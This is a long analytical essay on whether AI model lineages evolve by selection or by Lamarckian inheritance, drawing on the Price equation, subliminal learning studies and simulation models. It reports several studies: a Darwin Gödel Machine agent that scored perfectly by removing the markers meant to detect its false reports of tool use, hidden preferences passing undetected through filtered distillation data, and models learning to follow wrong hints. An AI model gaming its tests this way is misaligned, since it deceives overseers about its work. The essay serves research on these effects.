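These experiments concern programs that a computer can test automatically. Large commercial models are harder to study because laboratories seldom publish the versions they dropped. To study human inventions, Mesoudi proposed collecting cases systematically instead of relying on anecdotes. He also suggested simulating agents whose foresight ranges from none to perfect and comparing the results with historical records. AI developers could test themselves more directly.

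Before training begins, the developers would write down their predictions of each planned version's score on the target skill, any changes in its other behaviour, and whether they will keep it. People outside the team would then measure every version, including those the developers dropped. The forecasts would have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting that each version will behave like its parent.

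Selection among the versions added little if the developers correctly predicted how they would rank. If the developers foresaw only the average improvement, choosing the best version supplied the rest of the improvement. How much selection contributed could easily differ between traits. A team might predict coding scores well but have no idea which version would flatter its users most.

The fact that designers didn't foresee a trait is not by itself evidence that selection produced it. For example, every version of a model might flatter users because all of them learned from the same human ratings, in which case choosing between versions would not affect the flattery.

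A test like Luria and Delbrück's could help show whether that had happened. Developers would train several models, probably small ones because of the cost, with the same recipe but different random starting weights. If all of them flattered users to the same degree, the recipe would be the cause. If the degree varied widely between models, nobody would have designed the differences, and the developers' choice of which model to build on would affect how much its successors flattered people.

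## Is the passing on of trained traits Lamarckian?

If training has taught a model to flatter its users, and its developers start the next model from the same weights, that model will probably flatter them too. Many authors would call this Lamarckian, and the label matters because of what people infer from it. Gabora concludes that selection can't explain a process that keeps acquired traits. Some organisation theorists describe companies that learn as more Lamarckian than Darwinian, treating the two as alternatives. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, answer that the two theories are compatible, and that the Lamarckian label fits society and the economy badly.

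### Three meanings of "Lamarckian"

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner has untangled several ideas that the word runs together. Kronfeldner (2005), in *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity*, discusses three:

1. Inheritance of acquired traits: offspring receive what their parents gained during their lives.
2. Directed change: a new trait arises because it is useful, as when giraffes stretch for high leaves and their necks grow longer.
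3. Transformation: every individual changes in the same way, so the population changes without some individuals leaving more offspring than others.

Only transformation, in which all members of a species improve together, makes selection unnecessary, because it leaves no differences to select among. Lamarck assumed that animals of one species living in the same surroundings would have the same needs, form the same habits and so undergo the same changes.

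Kronfeldner asks what would happen if directed change reached only a few individuals. Their new trait would be useful from the start and their offspring would inherit it, but it would still have to spread through the population by selection. Suppose that 10 models out of 100 acquire a skill in training, and developers build twice as many successors from each of these as from each of the others. If every successor keeps its parent's weights, the share of skilled models rises from 10 to 47 per cent in three generations. Selection accounts for this spread, even though engineers aimed at the skill and the models acquired it in training.

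Darwin combined the ideas in much the same way. He accepted that the effects of use and disuse could be inherited, and also that changes in living conditions could make individual animals vary in different ways, which gave selection plenty of variation to act on.

Transformation does occur in AI. When a company updates the model behind its chatbot, all the running copies change at once, without competing. But the company may have picked the new version from ten candidates, in which case selection took place one step earlier.

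### Fleas, habits and genotypes

One dog can catch fleas and pass some of them to another. Hodgson, in *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, an essay from 2011 that disputes the claim in its title, points out that no biologist counts this as Lamarckian inheritance, although the second dog now has something that the first one acquired. Colds and contagious laughter raise the same difficulty. To exclude such cases, Hodgson and Knudsen argue, a definition needs the distinction between genotype and phenotype. Lamarckian inheritance then takes two steps:

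1. A change in the parent's phenotype alters the parent's own genotype and strengthens the instructions for that trait.
2. The parent passes the altered genotype on to its offspring.

The fleas fail at step 1, because they leave the dog's genes as they were.

Hodgson and Knudsen then look for something in society that could serve as a genotype. One candidate is habit, a disposition to behave in a certain way, with the behaviour itself as the phenotype. Suppose a cook toasts spices before grinding them until this becomes a habit, and an apprentice imitates the cook. The cook's behaviour has changed the cook's habit, as step 1 requires. But the apprentice copies the behaviour, and could have copied it from somebody who toasted the spices only once, by accident. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore call the step from behaviour to habit "a causal cul-de-sac", since it plays no part in passing the trait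 on. Hodgson later called the Lamarckian label "misleading rather than strictly wrong".

Their argument works for one apprentice but not for a chain of them. If an apprentice never turns the behaviour into a habit, the apprentice's own pupils will have nothing to copy, and the trait will not be passed on.

Hodgson and Knudsen also imagine a planet where giraffes do inherit acquired traits, and ask why the calves aren't born with their parents' rheumatism and failing eyesight. Something must stop useless and harmful acquired traits from accumulating, and natural selection is the only explanation they can find for such a filter in nature. They also doubt that a body could identify which genes to alter to reproduce a longer neck, and a mistake might produce larger feet instead.

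### Bacteria that store pieces of viruses

The bacteria that keep a piece of an attacking virus's DNA avoid that last problem. Koonin and Wolf set three conditions for Lamarckian change. Something in the environment must cause a heritable change, the change must affect specific genes, and it must help the organism cope with its cause. The bacteria meet all three, because they insert the virus's DNA at a particular place in the genome and the inserted DNA protects them against that virus. Koonin and Wolf call the mechanism "bona fide" Lamarckian.

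But this inheritance is short-lived. Even closely related bacteria carry different pieces, which suggests that a piece decays soon after the bacteria stop meeting the virus. One mutation is enough to make it useless, so only continued selection can preserve it.

Koonin and Wolf (2016) later found, in *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, that how directed the change is also varies between versions of the system. Some versions take in DNA at random, and the cells that happen to store the right piece survive. Others seem more discriminating. Two bacteria can therefore end up with the same inherited defence, one mostly through directed change and the other mostly through selection. *CRISPR*, a later article, adds that the machinery evolved because it helped cells to adapt, so a Darwinian process produced a Lamarckian one.

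### Four routes from one AI system to the next

AI systems pass on what they have learned in several ways, and the answer to the Lamarckian question differs between them.

| Route | Closest thing to a genotype | What the earlier source acquired | How it reaches the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a parent's weights | The weights | Changes to its weights | Developers copy the weights |
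| Distillation | Each model's own weights | Behaviour, from training or from instructions | The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers |
| Training on earlier models' published text | Each model's own weights | Habits of writing | The text ends up in the training data |
| Pretraining on human text | Nothing that people and models share | Knowledge and habits that people put into writing | The model learns to predict the text |

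Fine-tuning is the strongest case for calling the inheritance Lamarckian. *Instrumental succession* lists the split between "vehicle and replicator" among the things that AI systems lack, and training does change the same weights that get copied. But a bacterium has no separate germ line either, and its DNA is still distinct from its behaviour. Similarly, a model's weights determine how it will answer but are distinct from its answers.

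Once we draw the line between weights and behaviour, reinforcement learning follows Hodgson and Knudsen's two steps closely. People rate the model's answers, and those ratings lead to changes in its weights. Developers then copy the altered weights directly into the successor, which therefore inherits the changes. The training program also calculates how to adjust each weight to make a given behaviour more likely, a kind of calculation that Hodgson and Knudsen thought a body could hardly do.

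Some methods even keep the inherited and the acquired parts in separate files. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the parent's weights untouched and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W₀ is one of the parent's grids of weights, B and A are two much thinner grids that training fills in, and α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r is the width of the thin grids and limits how complicated the correction can be. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, whereas a correction of rank 8 needs only 64,000. A developer can pass on the parent with or without the correction, whereas a giraffe can't choose which of its traits to pass on.

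AI systems can also inherit acquired damage, as if a child inherited the rheumatism a parent had developed. Fine-tuning can damage skills the developers weren't thinking about, and a successor built on those weights starts out with the damage. Developers deal with this by testing versions and dropping the bad ones, which is the kind of filter Hodgson and Knudsen said Lamarckian inheritance would need.

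Distillation is more like the cook and the apprentice. The student receives none of the changes that training made to the teacher's weights, and there may have been no such changes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that students have picked up preferences from fine-tuned teachers and also from teachers that were only given an instruction, such as to love cats. In a single step of distillation, then, the teacher need not have learned anything, and Hodgson and Knudsen's objection holds.

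When a model picks up traits from published text, the process is more like catching fleas than inheriting a trait from a parent. A new model can pick up phrases from a rival's chatbot that its developers never chose as a teacher. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, point out that web pages increasingly contain text written by models, so chains of models learning from other models can form by accident. These chains are hard to trace, but not impossible. Vo and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers watermarked a model's output by adding a slight statistical bias to its choice of words. A purpose-built test could still detect the bias in a second model fine-tuned on that output.

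One could instead treat the text itself as the genotype, as the philosopher David Hull treated ideas. But then copying the text passes on a genotype rather than an acquired characteristic, so the Lamarckian label doesn't apply, for a different reason.

### Pretraining on human text

*Instrumental succession* calls pretraining analogous to Lamarckian inheritance because words and phrases that people use often also appear often in the training text, and so become part of the model's structure. This is a fair description of how a model learns from text, but it explains little about inheritance. What people learn doesn't alter any genotype that a model then receives. As the article points out, the text also records inborn human reactions, such as fear, alongside what people have learned. Pretraining absorbs both in the same way, so it doesn't distinguish acquired traits from inherited ones.

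Pretraining also doesn't pass traits from one model to the next. If a laboratory trains a successor from new random weights on the same human text, the successor learns from people all over again. Two students who read the same textbook will come to resemble each other without either inheriting anything from the other. It is reasonable to call pretraining Lamarckian if the word only means that something people learned ends up built into a new system, but pretraining doesn't meet Hodgson and Knudsen's definition.

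The article also says that pretraining loosely fits the Baldwin effect, in which animals that learn a useful skill survive more often, selection favours genetic variants that make the skill easier to learn, and over many generations the skill becomes close to an instinct. A single pretraining run has no competing variants, so the comparison leaves out selection. A closer parallel would be laboratories that try several network designs and keep those that learn most easily from text.

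### A love of owls that spreads through numbers

In all four routes, developers could in principle read the training data and decide what to pass on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case where reading it would not help, and named it subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the design:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
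3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the numbers that remain, without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students often name the teacher's favourite, and some reply with lines like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Vo and colleagues tested whether such a trait would last beyond one student. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with published weights, and fine-tuned a copy on 90 examples in which every answer named the owl. This teacher then generated 30,000 number sequences. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed the filter, used that student to generate new sequences for the next fresh copy, and continued for ten generations. Only the teacher's training data mentioned owls. The table combines three such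 lineages and gives the share of answers that named the owl when each model was asked to choose an animal.

| Model | Answers naming the owl |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% (0 of 300) |
| Teachers | 100% |
| First generation | 55.6% (100 of 180) |
| Tenth generation | 21.1% (38 of 180) |

Almost half the effect disappeared at the first step, but after that each generation kept about 90 per cent of the previous one's rate on average. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would eventually die out.

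This chain also shows where the cul-de-sac argument is weak. Every student began as a fresh copy of the original model, and none had an instruction about owls, so the preference could reach the tenth generation only by entering each student's weights in turn.

A trait can also be present without showing. The models had learned from the numbers with Qwen's standard system prompt in place. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation students never named the owl. But their activations, the values a network computes while answering, were still shifted in the same direction as those of the teachers trained on owls. The researchers then added the students' shift to the activations of an untouched copy of the original model, again without the prompt. At the strongest setting, the copy named the owl in 19 per cent of its answers. A developer who looked only at the students' answers could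 have concluded that the preference was gone.

### How far the effect reaches

Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because an unusually large share of the teachers' output passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds all named the owl every time, but the share of their output that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In a fourth lineage, where the teacher answered mostly in words and the filter removed nearly everything, the preference died out. The ten-generation figures therefore describe favourable cases. The results also show that the spread of an acquired trait can depend on an unrelated one, since the preference for owls spread only from teachers that reliably answered in numbers.

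Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, and it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It also depended on the system prompt. Training raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but the share was only 12.9 per cent when they removed the system prompt used in training. If they are right, developers who distil by adjusting all the weights run little risk of passing on hidden preferences. The risk for commercial models is unclear, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

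LoRA may succeed because a low-rank method is suited to learning simple corrections. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an instruction to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar addition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the same account in its title. The dependence on LoRA may therefore come from the mechanism and need not mean that the effect is an artifact.

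The number experiments work best when teacher and student come from the same original model. Cloud and colleagues helped explain why by proving that, if the two start from identical weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the objective used to train the teacher. This guarantee doesn't cover unrelated models. Numbers on a web page are therefore unlikely to carry one company's hidden preferences into another company's model, though ordinary prose may do so more easily.

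It is less clear what the student inherits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the earlier studies used teachers that liked something, such as owls, so their results can't distinguish a student that has come to like owls from one that is merely more likely to bring them up. Using teachers that dislike owls would help to separate the two. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, as well as or instead of the teacher's own. Such inexact copying is still inheritance in Lewontin's sense.

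### Inherited learning without design

The researchers deliberately gave the teacher its love of owls, but nothing in the students' training aimed at owls, and the filter was meant to keep out every word. A company that distilled a model to get a cheaper one that was good at arithmetic might, without noticing, also pass on a preference that nobody had asked for. That preference would be an inherited by-product of training designed to produce skill at arithmetic.

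Design also works without the inheritance of acquired traits. An engineer who finds a flaw in the training code can correct it and train the next model from new random weights. The new model may be better because the engineer set out to improve it, even though it inherits nothing the old model learned.

Critics who object that AI evolution is both designed and Lamarckian are making two objections, and a reply to one doesn't answer the other. Directed design can reduce the role of selection, whereas inherited learning can increase it. For example, if two companies distil models from different teachers, the student models may differ in ways neither company planned. If developers then build more often on one of them, its unplanned traits will spread along with the planned ones.

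## Measuring selection against learning and design

Suppose a population contains two equally common models. One agrees with users' false claims 20 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Developers build one successor on the first model and three on the second, and training cuts the rate by 15 percentage points in every successor. The average rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent. The developers favoured the less truthful model, but someone who saw only the averages might think they had favoured the more truthful one.

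The Price equation separates the two influences. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published the first version in 1970. A common form is:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is a model's value for some trait, and its fitness w is the number of successors that developers build on it. Δz is the difference in z between a model's successors and the model. A bar or an E means an average over the first generation. The covariance, Cov(w,z), is positive when models with more of the trait tend to have more successors and negative when they tend to have fewer.

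In the example, the average fitness is 2 and the average rate is 30. Multiplying each model's fitness by its rate and averaging gives 70. Subtracting 2 × 30 leaves a covariance of 10, and dividing by the average fitness gives a selection term of 5 points. The transmission term is −15 points, because every successor's rate is 15 points below its parent's. Selection therefore raised the average rate by 5 points and training lowered it by 15, for a net fall of 10.

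In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) explains that the first term defines selection and the second, the transmission term, collects everything else. The transmission term therefore includes deliberate design as well as learning, copying errors and accidents. If the developers had been trying to improve the models' arithmetic and the rate had fallen as a side effect, the equation would look the same. A large transmission term shows that successors differ from their parents in a consistent direction, but not that anyone intended the difference.

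### The same trend with and without selection

The songs in three simulated populations became simpler at almost the same pace, but for three different reasons. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations and tracked a single trait, how unpredictable each singer's songs were. Each new singer learned from five members of the previous generation.

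In the first population, singers with simple songs attracted more learners, who on average copied them accurately. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, learners preferred virtuosos with elaborate songs, but simplified what they heard so much that songs still became simpler. Selection caused all the change in the first population, caused none of it in the second, and worked against it in the third.

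The two models in the opening example are like the third population. Average scores over successive releases can't show which kind of population the models belong to.

Experiments with people have isolated the change that arises in transmission. In a transmission chain, one person hears a story or learns an invented language and reproduces it for one other person, who does the same for the next. Everyone has one "descendant", so the selection term is zero. According to Nettle, such chains still quickly produce regular grammar and some of the rhythms common to music around the world. The ten-generation chains of models that inherited a preference for owls had the same structure, so the whole decline in that preference belongs to the transmission term.

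Nettle uses the selection and transmission terms to distinguish Darwin's theory from Lamarck's. Lamarck explained good design by transmission, whereas Darwin saw that it could accumulate through selection even if the transmission term were zero, as it nearly always is in genetics. Nettle would call a case "Darwinian" only if individuals have clear ancestors and selection produces much of the design. By that standard, AI development could be Darwinian for some traits but not others.

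To calculate the terms, researchers need scores for parents and successors on the same test. They also need to know which models descend from which, which is often clear only when weights are copied. Nettle illustrates a further difficulty with two colleagues who revise a theory by sending drafts back and forth. Each repeatedly influences the other, so neither is the ancestor and their fitness has no clear value.

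### What the equation cannot show

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is always true and predicts nothing by itself. Some critics have compared it to a footballer who explains that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner partly accepts the comparison, but a child who has never seen football would need that explanation. Gardner thinks the equation is similarly valuable because it defines selection without assuming any particular mechanism.

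The selection term doesn't show what caused the selection, however. Suppose the model that agreed more often with false claims was also cheaper to run, and developers chose it only for its price. The agreeable trait would spread only because the cheaper model happened to have it, but the selection term would still be 5 points, just as if developers had wanted an agreeable model.

Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the Price equation's terms have causal meaning only if one adds assumptions about what causes what. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that their own reasoning leads to cases with hidden common causes, whose effects nobody can estimate, and that they then ignore these causes for simplicity. For AI models, price, speed and a company's reputation are obvious candidates for such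 causes. The covariance can't separate their effects from those of a trait such as agreeableness, but an experiment could help. Developers could compare versions that differ in agreeableness but not in price, and see which ones they still chose to build on.

The size of the selection term can depend on the choice of method. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the Price equation from the ordinary rule for a change in a product. The selection term measures the effect of changing the models' shares of the population with their traits held fixed. The other term measures the effect of then changing the traits, using the new shares.

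In the opening example, the order in which we calculate the two effects makes no difference, because training lowers both rates by the same amount. If training instead halves them, 20 becomes 10 and 40 becomes 20. In the Price equation, selection then raises the average by 5 points and training lowers it by 17.5. If we calculate the effect of training first, at the old shares, training lowers the average by 15 points and selection raises it by only 2.5. Both calculations give a total fall of 12.5 points. Frank argues that we can speak of causes only after choosing a what-if comparison and deciding what to hold fixed. There can therefore be more than one correct answer to how much selection contributed.

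### Selection among a model's answers

The split also depends on what counts as an individual. Dalla Riva treats whole models as the individuals. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) instead applies the Price equation within a single reinforcement learning run and treats a model's possible answers as the population. An answer's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero because an answer that repeats a user's mistake does so whichever version of the model produces it.

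The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint naming one of the options, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on the final model's answers. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is well worth following for a model that struggles with arithmetic.

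Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". Agreement spread because it often accompanied correct answers, even though the reward never favoured it. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation to calculate changes that added up to within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint. This shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the equation's terms accurately. It isn't evidence for a theory of how models change, because the equation is true by definition. The calculation needs the answers' probabilities after each step, so the researchers describe it as accounting rather than forecasting.

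The same training can therefore count as selection or as transmission. If the developers in the opening example lowered the rate by reinforcement learning, the 15-point fall is transmission when the population is models and selection when it is answers. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who attributes a change to selection has to name the population. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about which AI systems people copy and continue, so the population in their debate is models.

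### Lo and Zhao's three kinds of evolution

The Price equation describes the change in one generation after it has happened. Lo and Zhao compare how quickly selection and learning change a population over many generations, using the two-action population from their result about mistaken evaluators. This population grows fastest when f, the share choosing the first action, equals p, the probability that this action succeeds.

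Only one action succeeds in each generation, and anyone who chose the other leaves no offspring, so a lineage whose members always chose the likelier action would die out the first time it failed. Lo and Zhao call the loss from any share other than p growth regret. It is the negative logarithm of the growth fraction G given earlier:

$$R=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

A regret of 0.08 means that the lineage typically grows by about 8 per cent less in each generation than it could.

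The environment then changes permanently, and p takes a new value. A few individuals happen to behave in the way that suits the new environment, while the rest still behave in the way that suited the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population can adapt:

1. Darwinian: nobody's behaviour changes, and the better lineage gradually outgrows the other.
2. Lamarckian: the badly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
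3. Agent-directed: the badly adapted lineage also searches before it learns. It creates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator keeps the best variant.

"Lamarckian" here means only that offspring inherit what their parents learned. The learning rule is the one the bow makers followed in the guided variation model, with λ in place of a. Selection acts between the two lineages in all three cases.

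Lo and Zhao prove that regret eventually shrinks at a constant exponential rate in each case:

$$\kappa_D=2\Delta,\qquad \kappa_L=-2\log(1-\lambda),\qquad \kappa_A=-2\log(1-\lambda)+2G_n(\rho)$$

The subscripts stand for Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed. Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, which is also the better lineage's growth advantage. G_n(ρ) is the average gain from the best of n variants. The twos appear because regret near the best behaviour grows with the square of the distance from it.

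Search always adds something, so agent-directed evolution is faster than Lamarckian evolution. Lamarckian evolution has a higher long-run rate than Darwinian evolution only if learning is effective enough:

$$\lambda>1-e^{-\Delta}$$

In Lo and Zhao's main illustration, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6 and one individual in 10,000 is already well adapted. This makes Δ 0.081, so learning has to close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap each generation. They assume it closes 10 per cent. The agent-directed lineage creates one variant per generation, which can close up to half the gap. The table gives the average number of generations, over 200,000 simulated histories, that each population needs to reduce its regret to a given fraction of the starting value.

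| Kind of evolution | Long-run rate | Generations to 10% | Generations to 1% | Generations to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 0.82 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

The Darwinian population is slow mainly because the better lineage starts out rare. In the long run, the Darwinian population's regret falls by about 15 per cent per generation, close to the Lamarckian population's 19 per cent. But with an average growth advantage of 0.081, the better lineage takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. It would take about 27 if it started at one in ten.

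The condition also implies that selection can beat learning when the old behaviour fails badly. If p changed from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, learning would have to close 83 per cent of the gap in each generation to match selection's long-run rate. Learning therefore has the clearest advantage when the old behaviour is only moderately wrong or good variants are rare.

### What search adds

With a single variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from a second round of improvement in every generation. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant is at least slightly better than its parent, so this improvement needs no selection. Choosing among five variants reduces the time to 4.1 generations, and among twenty only to about 3.7, because even the best variant can close no more than half of the gap.

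If a single variant could close almost the whole gap, there would be no such ceiling, and the gain from search would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, as an example of search that puts speed ahead of cost. The agents reached their solution in about 88 hours.

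When variants cost money, it is worth creating more of them on easier problems. Suppose a generation's learning closes 10 per cent of the gap and each variant costs a twentieth as much as that learning. The cheapest strategy is then to create nine variants if each can close up to the whole gap, but only three if each can close up to a fifth of it. If a variant can close at most 0.5 per cent, creating any isn't worthwhile.

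Lo and Zhao use "natural selection" only for competition between the two lineages, but keeping the best of five variants is selection too. This selection happens within a lineage, so its effect appears in the transmission term of the Price equation when the individuals are lineages. Their finding that search outpaces natural selection therefore partly reflects that two rounds of selection are faster than one.

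### Why learning weakens selection

Gardner writes the selection term in a form that makes the effect of learning easy to see:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)=\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Var(z), the variance, measures how much individuals differ in the trait, and β measures how strongly fitness rises with the trait. Selection has no effect if either is zero, and shared learning removes the differences between individuals, as it did among the bow makers.

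In Lo and Zhao's illustration, after seven generations learning has roughly halved the gap between the lineages and cut the better lineage's growth advantage to less than a quarter of its starting value. That lineage started out rare and no longer has much chance to spread. Over the long run, the Lamarckian rate depends only on λ, not on the growth advantage Δ.

In the first generation, learning raises the share of the population choosing the first action by about 2 percentage points, from 40 to 42 per cent. Selection raises it by about 0.0003 points on average, because only one individual in 10,000 belongs to the better lineage. Selection is working, but its effect would be hard to detect by measuring this population.

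Weak learning can even slow a population's improvement. If learning closes only 1 per cent of the gap in each generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations to reduce its regret to 1 per cent, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one. The Lamarckian population is slower, even though learning is the only difference between the two, because learning improves the common lineage just enough to keep the rare one from replacing it. Under the model's equations, the rare lineage typically levels off at under 1 per cent of the population.

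This supports Gabora's claim that inherited learning drowns out selection, but only for learning that pulls the lineages towards the same behaviour.

### When the evaluator has the wrong target

When a lineage approaches a wrong target, its regret measured against that target still shrinks at the rate 2G_n(ρ) − 2 log(1 − λ). Its true regret levels off at the true regret of the wrong target.

Lo and Zhao cite a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect false reports of tool use. The agent had not fixed the fault that the test was meant to catch.

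In the model, natural selection can still correct the population, because the two lineages stop becoming more alike. One keeps the right behaviour while the other settles on the wrong one. The better lineage therefore keeps a growth advantage equal to the loss caused by the error, and the population's regret eventually shrinks at twice that rate.

The correction is slow. Suppose the right share is 60 per cent, the evaluator's target is 70, and the better lineage again starts at one in 10,000. The misdirected lineage gets very close to 70 per cent within about ten generations, but the better lineage takes about 400 to make up half the population. If the target is 62 per cent, the better lineage takes about 11,000 generations. The smaller error takes longer to correct because it reduces growth by less than 0.1 per cent per generation, compared with about 2 per cent for the larger one.

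Correction also requires that a better lineage survive. Lo and Zhao's model has no mutation, so if no one starts with the right behaviour, it can never appear. A company that retrained all its AI models to do well on one faulty test and deleted the older versions would have a similar problem, unless its engineers noticed the fault.

### The model's assumptions

Several of these results depend on assumptions that favour learning. There are only two lineages, and under Darwinian evolution no new behaviour can appear, so selection can only favour an existing lineage. The other mechanisms can reach the best behaviour even if nobody has it at the start. A Darwinian population with mutation could at least find it.

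Learning also moves toward the right target in every generation, except where Lo and Zhao deliberately give it the wrong one. Variants differ in how much they improve, but none gets worse. Real changes are much less reliable. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced many broken agents.

Lo and Zhao also hold λ, ρ and n constant, although a system that improved itself might get better at learning and searching, which could speed up its improvement further. They compare the mechanisms by counting generations, but a generation that includes learning and search may take more time and resources than one without them. The figures of 145, 22 and 6.2 illustrate how the mechanisms interact and are not estimates for actual AI development.

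### Simulated robots that inherit what they learn

Lo and Zhao's Darwinian population doesn't learn at all, so comparing it with the Lamarckian one combines the effect of learning with the effect of inheriting what was learned. An earlier experiment separated these effects. In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) evolved both the bodies and the controllers of simulated robots made of up to ten modules. The robots had 40 simulated seconds to visit a series of target points.

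Each population had 50 robots. In every generation, 25 new robots joined the 25 best from the generation before. Each newborn made 280 attempts to improve its controller before the researchers measured its fitness. In the Lamarckian populations, a robot's improved settings replaced its inherited ones and passed to its offspring with some mutations. In the Darwinian populations, robots learned in the same way, but their offspring received the original settings. Luo and colleagues ran each kind of population 20 times for 30 generations.

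At the end, average fitness was about 25 per cent higher in the Lamarckian populations. They had reached the Darwinian populations' final level by about generation 14, in roughly half the time. Lamarckian newborns also performed better before they had learned anything, so their advantage did not come only from learning more effectively.

The twofold gain in speed is much smaller than the nearly sevenfold gain in Lo and Zhao's illustration. This may be partly because the Darwinian robots could learn too, but the two studies differ in so many ways that the figures are only loosely comparable. The robot study also shows that inherited learning can work alongside selection. In both kinds of population, fitter robots were more likely to become parents, and the Lamarckian robots did better under the same rule.

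The Lamarckian populations lost their variety of body shapes faster. An inherited controller works best in a body like the parent's, so offspring that resembled their parents tended to score higher. The loss of variety did no harm in the experiment because the task never changed. Luo and colleagues warn that such a population might run out of variation in a changing environment.

*Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) simulated changing environments with much simpler agents. Each agent was a string of bits, and its fitness depended on how closely it matched the environment's string. Agents had to gather resources before they could copy themselves, and learning used up some of those resources. Darwinian agents didn't learn, Baldwinian agents learned but didn't pass on what they had learned, and Lamarckian agents learned and passed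 it on.

The Lamarckian agents did best when the environment changed quickly, and the Darwinian agents did best when it changed slowly, because the cost of learning then outweighed its benefit. In a constant environment, the Lamarckian agents did better than the Darwinian ones when the cost of learning was low and worse when it was high. Lo and Zhao include costs when they work out how many variants to create, but not when they rank the three kinds of evolution, so their ranking is of little use for cases where learning has a high cost.

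## Do markets and laboratories select in the sense the theory needs?

In a simulation, the programmer decides what counts as an individual and what counts as its offspring. Nobody has settled either question for commercial AI. A popular chatbot may run as a million copies but have only one successor, while a model that is never released to the public may have ten. Which of the two is fitter depends on whether we count copies or successors as offspring.

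### Running copies, weights, methods and firms

The running copies of a model resemble the trunks of an aspen grove, thousands of which can grow from one root system. Which aspens seem to be doing best can depend on whether we count trunks or groves. A model's copies are identical, so selection has no differences among them to act on, and starting another copy is closer to growth than to reproduction. Extra copies give a model a larger share of the world's conversations, which matters to anyone studying what people learn from AI, but they don't guarantee that later models will inherit anything from that model.

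Running copies can become separate individuals if each acquires lasting differences, such as stored memories or a rewritten prompt, that later copies inherit. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, all the agents shared one set of weights, and selection acted on their prompts.

| Individual | What counts as reproduction | A measure of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy with its own prompt or memory | Starting another copy with that prompt or memory | Number of such copies |
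| Set of weights | Building another model from it | Number of successors |
| Training method | Another team adopting it | Number of models trained with it |
| Company | Growth, or new companies that take over its ways of working | Market share |

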